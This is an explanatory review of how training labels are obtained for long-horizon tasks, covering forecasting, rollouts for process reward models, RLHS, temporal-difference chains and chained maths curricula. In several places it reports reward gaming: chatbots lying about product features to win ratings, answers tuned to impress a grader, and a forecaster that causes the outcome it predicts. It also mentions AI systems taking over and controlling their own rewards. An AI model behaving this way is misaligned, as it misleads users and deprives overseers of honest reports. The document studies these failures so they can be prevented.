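Chandak and colleagues consider waiting for new events too slow for training, and both groups used past events to avoid the delay. The horizon is still limited, because a training forecast has to start after the model's knowledge ends and resolve before training begins. Turtel and colleagues' training forecasts start between July 2024 and January 2025, and their test forecasts start in February 2025. A one-year forecast from the beginning of July 2024 would have had no label when the test period began.

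Newer models make this harder because their knowledge ends later. To train on five-year forecasts with known outcomes, a developer would need a model whose knowledge stopped at least five years ago. Lee and colleagues point out that older models have more usable events but are less capable and lack recent background knowledge. They also suggest training on events that newer models remember poorly, or on invented alternatives to real events. But an invented event has no real outcome, so its label is only as reliable as the method used to produce it.

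Longer waits also produce fewer separate outcomes. Seven months contain about thirty successive one-week changes in a share price, but only two successive three-month changes. A forecaster can get more labels by making predictions about many shares, but one recession may affect them all, and the labels then provide much less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes would.

Questions that resolve early can also give a misleading sample. If a model forecasts whether companies will default within two years, then after eight months only the companies that have already defaulted have a final label. Training on only those labels would teach the model that every company defaults. Lee and colleagues propose shortening the wait by using a later forecast as the label, but the label will then include any errors in that forecast.

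### Playing out the rest of a solution

A computer can sometimes play out the rest of a task in seconds. In mathematics, for example, a program can easily check a final answer against a known one, but checking an intermediate step is harder. To label a step, a language model called the *completer* produces several *rollouts*, which are continuations from that step to the end of the solution. The label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. The completer can finish the same solution as many times as the developer's budget allows, whereas a real event happens only once.

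Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used such labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores a solution step by step. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. Their *soft* label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and their *hard* label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 20 pens, so 76 are left. A solution contains a subtraction error, and the completer continues eight times from each step:

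| Step | Correct? | Rollouts that reach 76 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 96 − 20 = 66 | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| So 66 pens are left | No | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The hard label for the subtraction is wrong because the completer corrected the slip in two of its eight attempts. The soft label is better here, since its fall from 0.875 to 0.25 shows that something went wrong. But a soft label would also be low after a correct step in a problem that the completer rarely solves.

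Using more rollouts also makes a wrong step more likely to get a hard label of "correct". If the completer repairs a certain mistake 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for four rollouts, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. Using fewer rollouts makes the opposite error more likely. If a step is correct but the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time, four rollouts will label the step "wrong" 66% of the time.

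Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled 160 steps from school-level problems by hand. Their hard labels were right 86% of the time with four rollouts but less often with more, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. Training with the resulting reward model still raised Mistral-7B's score from 77.9% to 84.1% on the school-level problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones.

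Later work by researchers at Alibaba was less favourable. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on labels from rollouts, a language model judge, and people. They then tested whether each model could find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there was none. The scores below are the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict. The problems get harder from left to right.

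| Source of labels | GSM8K (school level) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

On the easiest problems, the model trained on rollout labels did better than the one trained on human labels, helped by about three times as many examples. It did far worse on the olympiad problems, where it recognised only 41% of fully correct solutions as correct, compared with 87% for the model trained on human labels. This would be expected if the completer often failed on hard problems and so marked good steps as bad. The human labels covered only solutions to MATH problems, but training on them carried over much better to the harder sets.

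Zhang and colleagues explain that a rollout measures the completer's chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the present step is correct. That chance is what matters when choosing the best of eight finished answers, and the rollout-trained model did this slightly better than the other two, scoring 65.9% against 65.3% and 64.9%. All three did a little worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Picking answers also hides errors in the reasoning, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, which happened more often on harder problems.

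One remedy is to keep only the solutions for which the rollouts and a model judge give the same location for the first error. Zhang and colleagues found that this left about 40% of the data, but a model trained on it found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, rely on rollouts alone but adjust for the completer's ability. They found that rollouts tend to label correct steps as wrong on questions the completer seldom solves. They therefore run step-by-step rollouts only on questions it usually gets right. Near the first apparent error, they divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from scratch. If the completer solves a question 80% of the time from scratch but only 50% of the time after a certain step, the label is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.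 The method improved the score for finding errors from 19.9 to 59.1, using small completers. However, it avoids questions beyond the completer's ability, where a better check would be most useful.

Rollouts also require a lot of computation. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts, at eight per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a search for the first wrong step that needs fewer rollouts. The program tests a step in the middle, then continues in the earlier or later half depending on the result. For ten steps, this takes at most four tests, or 32 rollouts. But one misleading test can send the search into the wrong half. In the pen example, this would happen if the completer's lucky corrections made the faulty subtraction look sound.

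### Showing raters simulated consequences

Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give immediately after a conversation. If the chatbot was advising a customer on what to buy, the rater has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. A chatbot can therefore get high ratings by making a poor product sound good. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the rater has seen a simulated outcome.

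In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can look up the features in a table that the customer can't see. The customer then buys one of the products or none, and a language model simulates what the customer finds out afterwards. For most of the study, a language model also played the customer and the rater. As the rater, it compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one, either before or after the simulated outcome. They trained chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons.

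Because the table fixes the facts, they could also calculate how well the customer had really done. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $400 scores 0.8.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real results got steadily worse and ended below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With ratings after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real results both rose, and the chatbot said that none of the options had 8K. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with human participants, and their method improved both results and satisfaction.

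They argue that the method can remove the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is inaccurate. If the simulator has no access to the conversation, nothing the chatbot tells the customer can affect the simulated outcome. But the simulator's errors still matter. If it wrongly assumes that cheap laptops last for five years, raters will prefer a chatbot that recommends cheap laptops, and training will reinforce that advice even though the chatbot never tried to deceive anyone.

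In the shopping experiment, a table shows whether the television has the required resolution, but no such table exists for whether someone will be glad in five years to have changed careers. A mathematics rollout simulates only the route to an answer, which is then compared with a known one, while a career rollout has to simulate the outcome as well. Testing the simulator's five-year predictions against real careers would mean waiting five years or finding good records of people who made the same choice at least that long ago.

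## Chaining short forecasts to reach a distant outcome

On Monday, a weather forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday. On Tuesday, after seeing another day's weather, the forecaster raises the chance to 75%. If Tuesday's forecasts are usually better than Monday's, they can serve as provisional labels for Monday's forecasts without waiting for Saturday. Lee and colleagues suggested training language models with this decades-old method. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) used the weather example to explain the method and proved that it arrives at the right forecasts in some simple cases.

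### Learning from the next forecast

The usual rule for *temporal-difference learning* is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the current situation, and V(s) is the current estimate of what will follow from it. One step later the situation is s′ and its estimate is V(s′), with r being any reward received in between. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old V(s).

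For the rain forecast, r is 0 all week and γ is 1, so the rule moves Monday's forecast part of the way towards Tuesday's. If α is 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday rises from 0.50 to 0.525. On Saturday, the outcome, 1 or 0, replaces V(s′).

Sutton starts from the fact that the error in a forecast is the sum of all the later changes. If P_1 to P_m are successive forecasts and z is the outcome, then

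z − P_t = (P_{t+1} − P_t) + (P_{t+2} − P_{t+1}) + … + (z − P_m).

A program can therefore apply each change to all the earlier forecasts as soon as it occurs. By the end of the week, it will have made the same total correction as a program that waited for Saturday. Sutton calls this version TD(1). In TD(0), the rule above, each change corrects only the forecast just before it. With λ between 0 and 1, TD(λ) also corrects older forecasts, but multiplies the correction by λ for each step back.

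TD(0) can learn more from limited data than training on final outcomes, as Sutton shows with a board game. Suppose long experience shows that a certain position loses 90% of the time. A player reaches it from a position nobody has seen before and happens to win. Training on the outcome would label the new position a win. TD(0) would label it with the 10% chance of winning from the familiar position, which is probably closer to the truth because the luck came later in the game.

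Sutton tested this on a random walk along a row of seven squares. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal chance until it reaches an end, and the task is to estimate the chance of finishing on the right from each square. The program learned from sets of ten walks, and Sutton averaged the errors over 100 sets. When the program went over the same ten walks repeatedly, TD(0) had the lowest error and training on the outcomes had the highest. The original chart was wrong. The corrected chart in a later *Erratum* has an error scale running from 0.19 to 0.25, so TD(0)'s error was at most about a quarter lower.

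When the program trained on each walk only once, a λ of about 0.3 worked best. TD(0) learned more slowly because the outcome at first corrects only the last forecast before it. Earlier forecasts improve on later passes, once the forecasts used to label them have improved.

The board game also shows how the method can fail. If a player who reaches the usually losing position from the new one always wins, the 10% label is badly wrong, and training on outcomes would have been better. The next forecast is a good label only if it takes account of everything relevant that was known at the previous step.

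### Why honest forecasting earns the best score

Someone who expects to believe next month that an event is 80% likely has no reason to say 60% today. New evidence may change a forecast, but a forecaster who knew which way it would move on average should already have moved. In symbols, if E_t is the expectation given what the forecaster knows at time t,

E_t[E_{t+1}[z]] = E_t[z].

Suppose a forecaster in August gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and expects new polls to move this to either 70% or 50% by September, with equal probability. The best August prediction of the September forecast is the average of the two, 60%, because predicting the mean minimizes expected squared error.

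Now suppose that the forecasts are 0.60 in August, 0.70 in September and 0.80 in October, and the candidate wins:

| Comparison | Difference | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| August with September | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| September with October | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| October with the result | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| August with the result | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The squared errors of the three links add up to 0.06, well below the direct squared error of 0.16. The unsquared differences do add up to the direct difference, but squaring their sum also adds twice the product of each pair, which here comes to 0.10 in total. These products are positive because the forecast rose every time.

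If a forecaster is calibrated at every link, the next month's change averages zero whether the forecast has just risen or fallen, so the products also average zero. For example, suppose the forecast starts at 0.6 in August, moves up or down by 0.10 with equal chance in September and again in October, and the candidate wins as often as October's forecast implies. The average link errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.22, which add up to 0.24. August's average direct error is also 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4).

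The totals no longer match if the changes are predictable. Suppose the forecast always goes from 0.60 to 0.70 to 0.80, and the candidate wins 80% of the time. The errors of the links then add up to 0.18 on average, while the direct error averages 0.20. The chain therefore understates the error in August's forecast, and August's forecaster receives a penalty of only 0.01.

### A chain for a model that wants its reward soon

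Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, proposes using such a chain to get honest answers from AI models that mainly seek reward that arrives soon after they answer. Arun calls this kind of model a *myopic fitness-seeker*.

In Arun's story, developers can wait up to about a month for an outcome before rewarding the model. When a question takes longer to resolve, a second model grades the answer immediately. The forecasting model's one-week and two-week forecasts are excellent, but its three-month forecast of an election is poor, though polished and persuasive. It could have done better, but it learned in training that answers to such questions are rewarded for impressing the grader.

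Arun's remedy is to replace the three-month question with three questions a month apart:

1. On 7 August, the developers ask the model what it will forecast on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October. They use the answer to score August's.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use that answer to score September's.
4. On 7 November, the election result scores October's answer.

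Every answer now earns its reward within a month. In October, the model does best by answering honestly, because its answer is scored against the result. A model that understands this in September should expect an honest October answer, so its best forecast of that answer is its own honest estimate of the result. The same reasoning applies to August. If the model foresaw a mistake in its October answer, it should also expect an equally capable October version to notice and avoid it.

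The model is not rewarded for making September's answer agree with August's, because otherwise it could earn the reward by repeating the same answer. The election result is just as important, because without it the model could answer 50% every month and make no errors.

The calculation is the same as in temporal-difference learning with r = 0 and γ = 1. But Sutton's program has to learn how to forecast, while Arun assumes the model can mostly do this already and needs a reason to. The developers would explain the arrangement to the model, and Arun hopes this would work fairly well even before any training.

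This assumption matters a lot for very long questions. A chain gives the model a reward sooner, but the election result still arrives in November. For a question about 2050, every label before 2050 would be another forecast. A model that already forecasts well might give useful answers from the start, but one that had to learn from these labels would get no ground truth from that chain for decades.

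### The same idea in prediction markets

People also dislike waiting for a distant payoff. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Johnathan Mann's *Iterative Prediction Markets* describes a market on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. A trader who buys "no" at 90%, six and a half years ahead, earns about 1.5% a year if right. Mann suggests a series of yearly markets instead. Traders in each one bet on the next year's market, and the last market pays out according to whether the event happened.

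Mann describes each market as predicting whether the next market will lean towards "yes" or "no". A reader objects that this would fail for a question like whether a die will land on six. The chance is one in six, so every market leans towards "no", and traders can confidently push all the earlier prices to 0%. Settling each market at the next one's actual price avoids this problem, just as Arun's chain scores each forecast against the next probability.

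The same reader raises a harder problem, which is that traders lose interest on money tied up until 2030. Even if they are certain of "no", they may pay only 90% for it this year, 91% the next and so on. Linking the markets doesn't remove this discount, because each year's traders can see that the next year's price will be slightly higher. Arun's chain avoids the discount by counting all rewards equally, whenever they arrive, but this works only if the model also values them equally.

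A comment on *Higher-Order Forecasts* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a similar chain running to 2050. One reply pointed out that busy markets already work like this. A trader who expects the price to rise next week buys now and sells then, without waiting for the outcome. In a market with little trading, the next price may not reflect the real odds, so predicting it is less informative. Another commenter warned that markets about other markets are generally easier to manipulate than markets about facts.

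### How a small bias grows along the chain

The argument for honesty works backwards from the result, and a bias can accumulate in the same direction. Suppose the model has an optimistic bias that adds 0.02 to every answer. If an honest forecast is 0.50, the last answer before the result is 0.52. The answer before that is a forecast of 0.52 plus another 0.02, or 0.54. With ten links, the first answer is 0.70.

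Errors from a lack of skill, by contrast, don't grow with the length of the chain. If the model estimates a candidate's chance at 50% because it can't tell that the real chance is 70%, its last forecast is 20 percentage points too low. The model expects to give that 50% answer, so its earlier forecasts are also 50%, and the error is the same whether the chain has two links or ten. Arun adds that a model with a fixed tendency to predict a good outcome would also apply the bias only once. The bias accumulates when the model adds it to an answer that it already expects to be biased.

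How fast it accumulates depends on the score. Arun considers a model that values a higher forecast p for its own sake, as if it received a bonus b × p on top of its score. Let m be the next forecast that it expects. With the Brier score, the model does best by stating

p = m + b/2,

which adds the same amount at every link. With the log score, weighted by the next forecast, it does best by stating

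p = m + b × p(1 − p).

With the log score, the amount added to a forecast p is roughly proportional to p when p is small, so low forecasts grow by about the same percentage at each link. Arun therefore says the bias compounds linearly with the Brier score and exponentially with the log score.

Exponential growth isn't always worse, though. The table uses bonuses that shift a forecast of 50% by about two percentage points at the first link, and shows the result after ten links:

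| Honest forecast | With Brier score | With log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 69% |
| 5% | 25% | 11% |

For the unlikely event, the log score does much less damage because it penalises a shift near 0% more heavily.

Arun expects training to correct such biases quickly, because each one creates a visible gap between one answer and the next. The correction may be weak if the gaps are small. A bias of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to the average squared error at each link, or 0.004 over ten links, while the accumulated bias of 0.20 would add 0.04 to the direct error. Small biases can also be hard to detect. If forecasts typically move by 0.10 in a month, developers would need about 100 independent questions for an average drift of 0.02 at one link to be twice its standard error.

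### When learning from later estimates goes wrong

Even without a deliberate bias, a program may be unable to represent the right forecast for every situation. In Sutton's random walk, each square has its own number, so any set of forecasts is possible. A program that must cover millions of situations uses fewer numbers than there are situations, so changing one forecast also changes others.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied programs whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that such a program settles on a stable set of weights if it learns from situations in the order in which they really occur, with a discount below 1 and steps that shrink suitably. Its final error is at most

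(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any weights could achieve. For TD(0) this limit is 10 when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99. For TD(1) it is always 1. A footnote gives a tighter bound, which lowers the two limits for TD(0) to about 2.3 and 7.1.

These bounds describe worst cases, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that a λ below 1 often speeds up learning in practice. But neither bound helps with the election chain, where γ is 1 and the bound for TD(0) becomes infinite. However, Sutton proved that TD(0) works without a discount on sequences that end, provided the program can represent the right estimate for every situation, as it can in the random walk.

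If a program picks its training examples in some other way, the weights may grow without limit. Suppose two situations follow one another and the outcome is always 0. The program estimates w for the first and 2w for the second, so the right value of w is 0. Training on the first link moves w towards 2w, raising it by αw. Training on the second link compares 2w with 0 and lowers w by 4αw, because changing w changes that estimate twice as much. If the program trains on both links equally often, w shrinks to 0. If it trains on the first link more than four times as often as on the second, w grows and the estimates get steadily worse.

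A forecasting chain can have the same imbalance, although its probabilities can't grow beyond 1. If most questions are still years from their outcomes, developers will have many early links to train on and few final ones. Training could then move the early forecasts towards later forecasts that hardly any outcomes have corrected.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also built a case in which learning fails even though the program sees everything in its natural order. The program's estimates trace a spiral as a single number changes, and learning moves them further and further from the true values, which are all zero. They call the example somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks can fail in this way. Since language models are neural networks, the 1997 proof doesn't guarantee that a chain of their forecasts will settle on the right answers.

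### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Arun gives the example of AI companies that use a shared forecaster to help them agree on cautious release schedules. The model forecasts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each company reads this, decides that it can't risk being slow alone, and speeds up too, so the forecast turns out to be accurate largely because it was published.

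Suppose a forecast of 20% would reassure the companies enough to make the chance of a race 20%, while a forecast of 95% would alarm them enough to make it 95%. Both forecasts would be calibrated. The expected Brier score would be 0.16 for the first and about 0.05 for the second, so the model would get a better score by causing the race.

In a chain, a short-sighted model has an incentive to influence its next forecast, though no direct incentive to influence the election. A public August forecast could sway voters and so change the polls that September's forecast will use. Arun expects the problem to get much harder if the model also acts between forecasts, because it would have more ways to make its predictions come true. Using the model only for forecasts would limit this but also make it less useful.

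One possible solution is to ask what would happen if nobody used such a forecaster. Another is to build a model that ignores how its answers affect other people's behaviour. Arun says both have problems. In the first case, there may be no ground truth for the last link, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. Developers could keep the forecasts secret until the outcome is known, but then nobody could act on them.

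### What else the proposal needs

The developers must still control the final score when the outcome arrives. If AI systems seized power, they could control the rewards, so a model asked whether this will happen may give the answer those systems would reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any such takeover. Developers could also ask about early warning signs, such as the first failures of the measures that keep AI systems under control. The final measurement must also be hard to tamper with, especially if developers then train other systems to get good forecasts.

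The model also has to believe that the scoring will happen. If it thinks the August question is a test that nobody will follow up, it has no reason to be honest and may go back to writing whatever looks good now. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to score forecasts. Rewarding only some of the forecasts might work almost as well, provided the model believes those rewards will happen.

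The method also requires a model whose goal is to get reward. If the model has learned to aim for flattery instead, chaining forecasts won't change that. Developers may find it hard to tell which goal a model has, since a model with either goal would produce impressive long-range answers.

Developers may not need a chain, according to published replies to the proposal. They could instead train the model on events that have already resolved, as Turtel and colleagues did, and use an older set of training data for questions that reach several years ahead. This seems simpler for teaching a model to forecast, but it may not help with Arun's problem if the model can distinguish past questions from real ones, because it could then identify the questions that nobody can check soon.

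Another reply is about safety. A model that optimizes only for the near future is appealing partly because it doesn't make long-range plans, but chaining uses such a model to build a system that looks further ahead. Arun considers whether the model might cooperate with its later versions to make the rewards easier to get, but doubts it could do much just by answering the same question each month.

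Arun reports no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a test since. Sutton's results show that programs can learn from later forecasts, but they don't show that explaining the scoring to a language model will make it answer honestly. Developers could test this without waiting years by training a model to give honest one-week forecasts but merely impressive four-week ones, then seeing whether a chain of four one-week questions improves the four-week forecasts.

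### Forecasts that agree and are still wrong

Some methods score forecasts without using the final outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes *reciprocal scoring*, in which teams of forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's answers. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, it is natural for them all to give the most accurate answer they can. But teams lose no reward for a mistake they all share.

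*Consistency checks*, like those that Chandak and colleagues ran on their long-range questions, also need no outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such checks. One compares the forecast for an event P with the forecasts that the model would make after learning whether Q had happened:

F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)).

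The principle behind the chain, applied at a single moment, is that today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it.

Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could make from it, whatever happens. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both and be sure of a gain. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, their measure is

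−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

It is 0 when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 give about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they give about 0.06 because the same error matters more near certainty.

The researchers compared these measures with Brier scores on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. More consistent models tended to be more accurate. Some checks were much more informative than others, and those involving conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at above 0.9.

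A model that answers 50% to everything helps explain the difference. It passes seven of the ten checks, including the one above, but fails the check that the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q given P equals the chance of both, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Passing that check takes some understanding of how events relate, and a model with that understanding may also forecast better.

Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate, despite the correlation. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks that the program used, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate.

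An adjustment like this can remove a contradiction without showing which answer was wrong. If a model gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite a 30% chance, the adjusted forecasts could be 90% and 10%, 70% and 30%, or somewhere in between, and only evidence about the event can show which pair is best.

Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can use them immediately to find contradictions in a model's long-range forecasts.

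## From short and easy tasks to long and hard ones

Unlike long-range forecasts, some long tasks have a known answer from the start, because people build them from short problems that a program can check. It takes less work to train a model on easy problems with known answers and then use it on hard ones.

### Building a long problem from short ones

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, linked problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. If problem j turns the input x_j into the answer y_j, then

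y_j = f_j(x_j) and x_{j+1} = φ_j(y_j).

The *adapter* φ_j converts one answer into the next input. It may pass the number on unchanged or, say, multiply it by ten. Here is a chain with five links:

| Link | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. What does she earn? | 18 |
| 2 | Ella earns $18 for 3 hours of dog walking. What would she earn for 12 hours? | 72 |
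| 3 | Peter buys 72 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. What does he pay? | 20 |
| 4 | Fred makes 20 gallons of root beer and loses 4, 7 and 5 gallons. Four people share the rest. How much does each get? | 1 |
| 5 | Craig has $40. He buys 6 squirt guns at $2 and 1 pack of balloons at $3. What is left? | 25 |

The prompt has letters in place of the numbers that come from earlier links, and the program checks only whether the model's final answer is 25. Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered −20 before training and 25 after. In the earlier attempt, it solved the first three links but then divided Peter's $20 by four and used the resulting 5 as the number of gallons Fred had made.

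Putting a new number into a problem changes its answer, so Motwani and colleagues recompute the answer at every link. A substitution can also make a problem impossible. If Peter had paid $10, for example, Fred would have made only 10 gallons but lost 16. The researchers therefore check that each value has the right type and falls within a sensible range.

Chains of harder problems, from the MATH collection, keep the original numbers and change only the wording. If the last answer was 18 and the next problem needs a 20, the 20 can be written as "the previous answer plus 2", so the answer to the next problem stays the same.

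### Why accuracy falls faster than expected

If the model's errors at different links were independent, its accuracy on a chain of n links would be its single-problem accuracy raised to the power n. It solved 82.79% of single problems, so it would then have solved 68.54% of pairs, but it solved only 35.06%.

| Links | Expected if errors are independent | Before training | After training on single problems | After the full curriculum |
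|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.79% | 82.79% | 83.24% | 85.97% |
| 2 | 68.54% | 35.06% | 39.42% | 58.51% |
| 3 | 56.75% | 20.07% | 18.37% | 36.39% |
| 4 | 46.98% | 6.70% | 2.95% | 18.77% |
| 5 | 38.89% | 3.57% | 2.08% | 9.82% |

Motwani and colleagues also extended the single-problem training until it used as much computation as the whole curriculum. Accuracy on single problems rose to 86.80%, slightly higher than with the curriculum, but accuracy on pairs was only 37.14%. Better accuracy on single problems therefore can't explain why the curriculum helped so much with pairs.

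The researchers explain the gap by separating two kinds of reliability. If s_j is the chance that everything is still correct after link j, then

s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}.

Here p is the chance of solving a problem on its own, and σ_j is the reliability of whatever else link j requires, such as remembering which number goes where. For a single problem, σ_1 is 1. The figures for pairs imply that σ_2 was 0.51 before training and 0.79 after the curriculum. If p had improved by the same amount but σ_2 had stayed at 0.51, accuracy on pairs would have risen only to about 38%.

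But σ_j includes anything that makes a problem harder inside a chain, some of which may have little to do with long tasks. Substitution can produce unfamiliar numbers, which a small model may find harder than the originals. The MATH chains leave the numbers unchanged, and on them a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, came much closer to the accuracy that independence predicts. It solved 74% of single problems before training, which predicts 54.8% on pairs, 40.5% on chains of three and 30.0% on chains of four. It actually solved 52.6%, 29.4% and 26.0%, with the largest shortfall on chains of three. The smaller gap could come from the larger model, from the unchanged numbers, or from the model recalling the answer to a familiar problem without solving the earlier links.

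A separate experiment supports the idea that models need training on chains themselves. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tests models on repeated insertions into a data structure, so every link uses the same simple skill. Training on single insertions improved performance on long sequences only marginally, while training on sequences improved performance on both single insertions and long sequences. Accuracy still dropped sharply with length, because one early mistake can make every later step wrong. Models that reason at length before answering may also have trouble dividing their effort sensibly among several problems. *R-Horizon* (2025), which also links existing problems into dependent sequences, attributes this to overthinking.

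### Training one length at a time

The curriculum starts with single problems and moves up to chains of two, three, four and five. Each stage has 200 chains, runs for 200 training steps, and starts from the previous stage's best version of the model.

The model makes 16 attempts at each chain, and training reinforces those that end in the right answer. If all 16 fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing. *Composition-RL* (2026) notes that the same happens when every attempt is right. Linking easy problems together makes them hard enough to learn from again.

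Before training, the model solved 3.57% of five-link chains. If all these chains were equally hard, 44% of them would produce at least one success in 16 attempts. After training on chains of up to four links, the model solved 9.23% of five-link chains, which would raise the share with at least one success to 79%. Each stage of training therefore makes the next one easier to learn from, because more of its chains produce a success.

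In a simplified model of training, Motwani and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed for a useful update is roughly proportional to one divided by the success rate. If each link succeeds half the time, a chain of five needs about 32 attempts and a chain of twenty needs about a million. With a curriculum that moves from short chains to long ones, the number grows only in proportion to the length of the chain.

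This result assumes that the model masters each length before moving on to the next. To solve half of all five-link chains, for example, it would need to get each link right about 87% of the time, and so solve about 76% of pairs. In the experiment, it moved on when it was solving 56% of pairs.

The other training schedules did worse. Training only on five-link chains left accuracy on those chains at 1.49%. Mixing all five lengths from the start reduced accuracy on pairs from the untrained model's 35.06% to 12.66%. The theory predicts that training on a mixture will be several times slower, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell.

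The full curriculum also helped with chains longer than any in training. Accuracy rose from 0% to 3.53% at six links, from 0.79% to 3.17% at seven, and from 0% to 2.22% at eight. Figures this small are noisy, which may be why the untrained model scored higher at seven links than at six. But the curriculum-trained model also solved more of these chains when each model had 128 attempts. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned something new and didn't just become more consistent at what it could already do.

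Long chains cost almost nothing to make here, but real long tasks are expensive, so the researchers tried using fewer long examples. When they trained the model on 175, 100, 75 and 50 chains of one, two, three and four links, instead of 100 of each, it did about as well at every length, but it had to process 24% more text during training.

### Gains on other problems

The model that trained on chains of school problems also improved on tests that nobody had built as chains:

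| Test | Before training | After training on single problems | After the full curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.20% | 66.20% | 69.20% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.10% | 6.88% | 10.52% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.77% | 2.71% | 3.02% |
| Propositional logic | 22.90% | 12.40% | 47.10% |
| LongBench-v2 (long documents) | 35.00% | 35.30% | 37.90% |

AIME is a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The 2024 score doubled, but the test has 30 problems, so the average number solved rose only from about 1.5 to 3.2. On the 2025 test, single-problem training produced most of the gain. Scores fell on geometry, from 3.7% to 2.6%, and on a test based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules update a grid of cells, from 76.2% to 74.9%.

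Motwani and colleagues looked at which AIME problems the model had newly learned to solve. They drew each solution as a graph whose height is the number of calculations that must be done in sequence and whose width reflects how many values the solver must track at once. The newly solved problems had an average height of 10.3 and width of 4.7, compared with 6.75 and 8 for those the model could solve before, so they were longer and narrower, like the training chains. The comparison covers only a few problems, but it suggests that chain training may help less when a task requires tracking many things at once.

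Other researchers have extended the method beyond school mathematics. *Composition-RL* reports that training on chains that combine physics and mathematics problems worked better than training on the two subjects' problems separately or mixed together. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) applies the idea to programs that generate problems and check the answers. If programs can check the outputs of both f and g, they can also check the output of g(f(x)).

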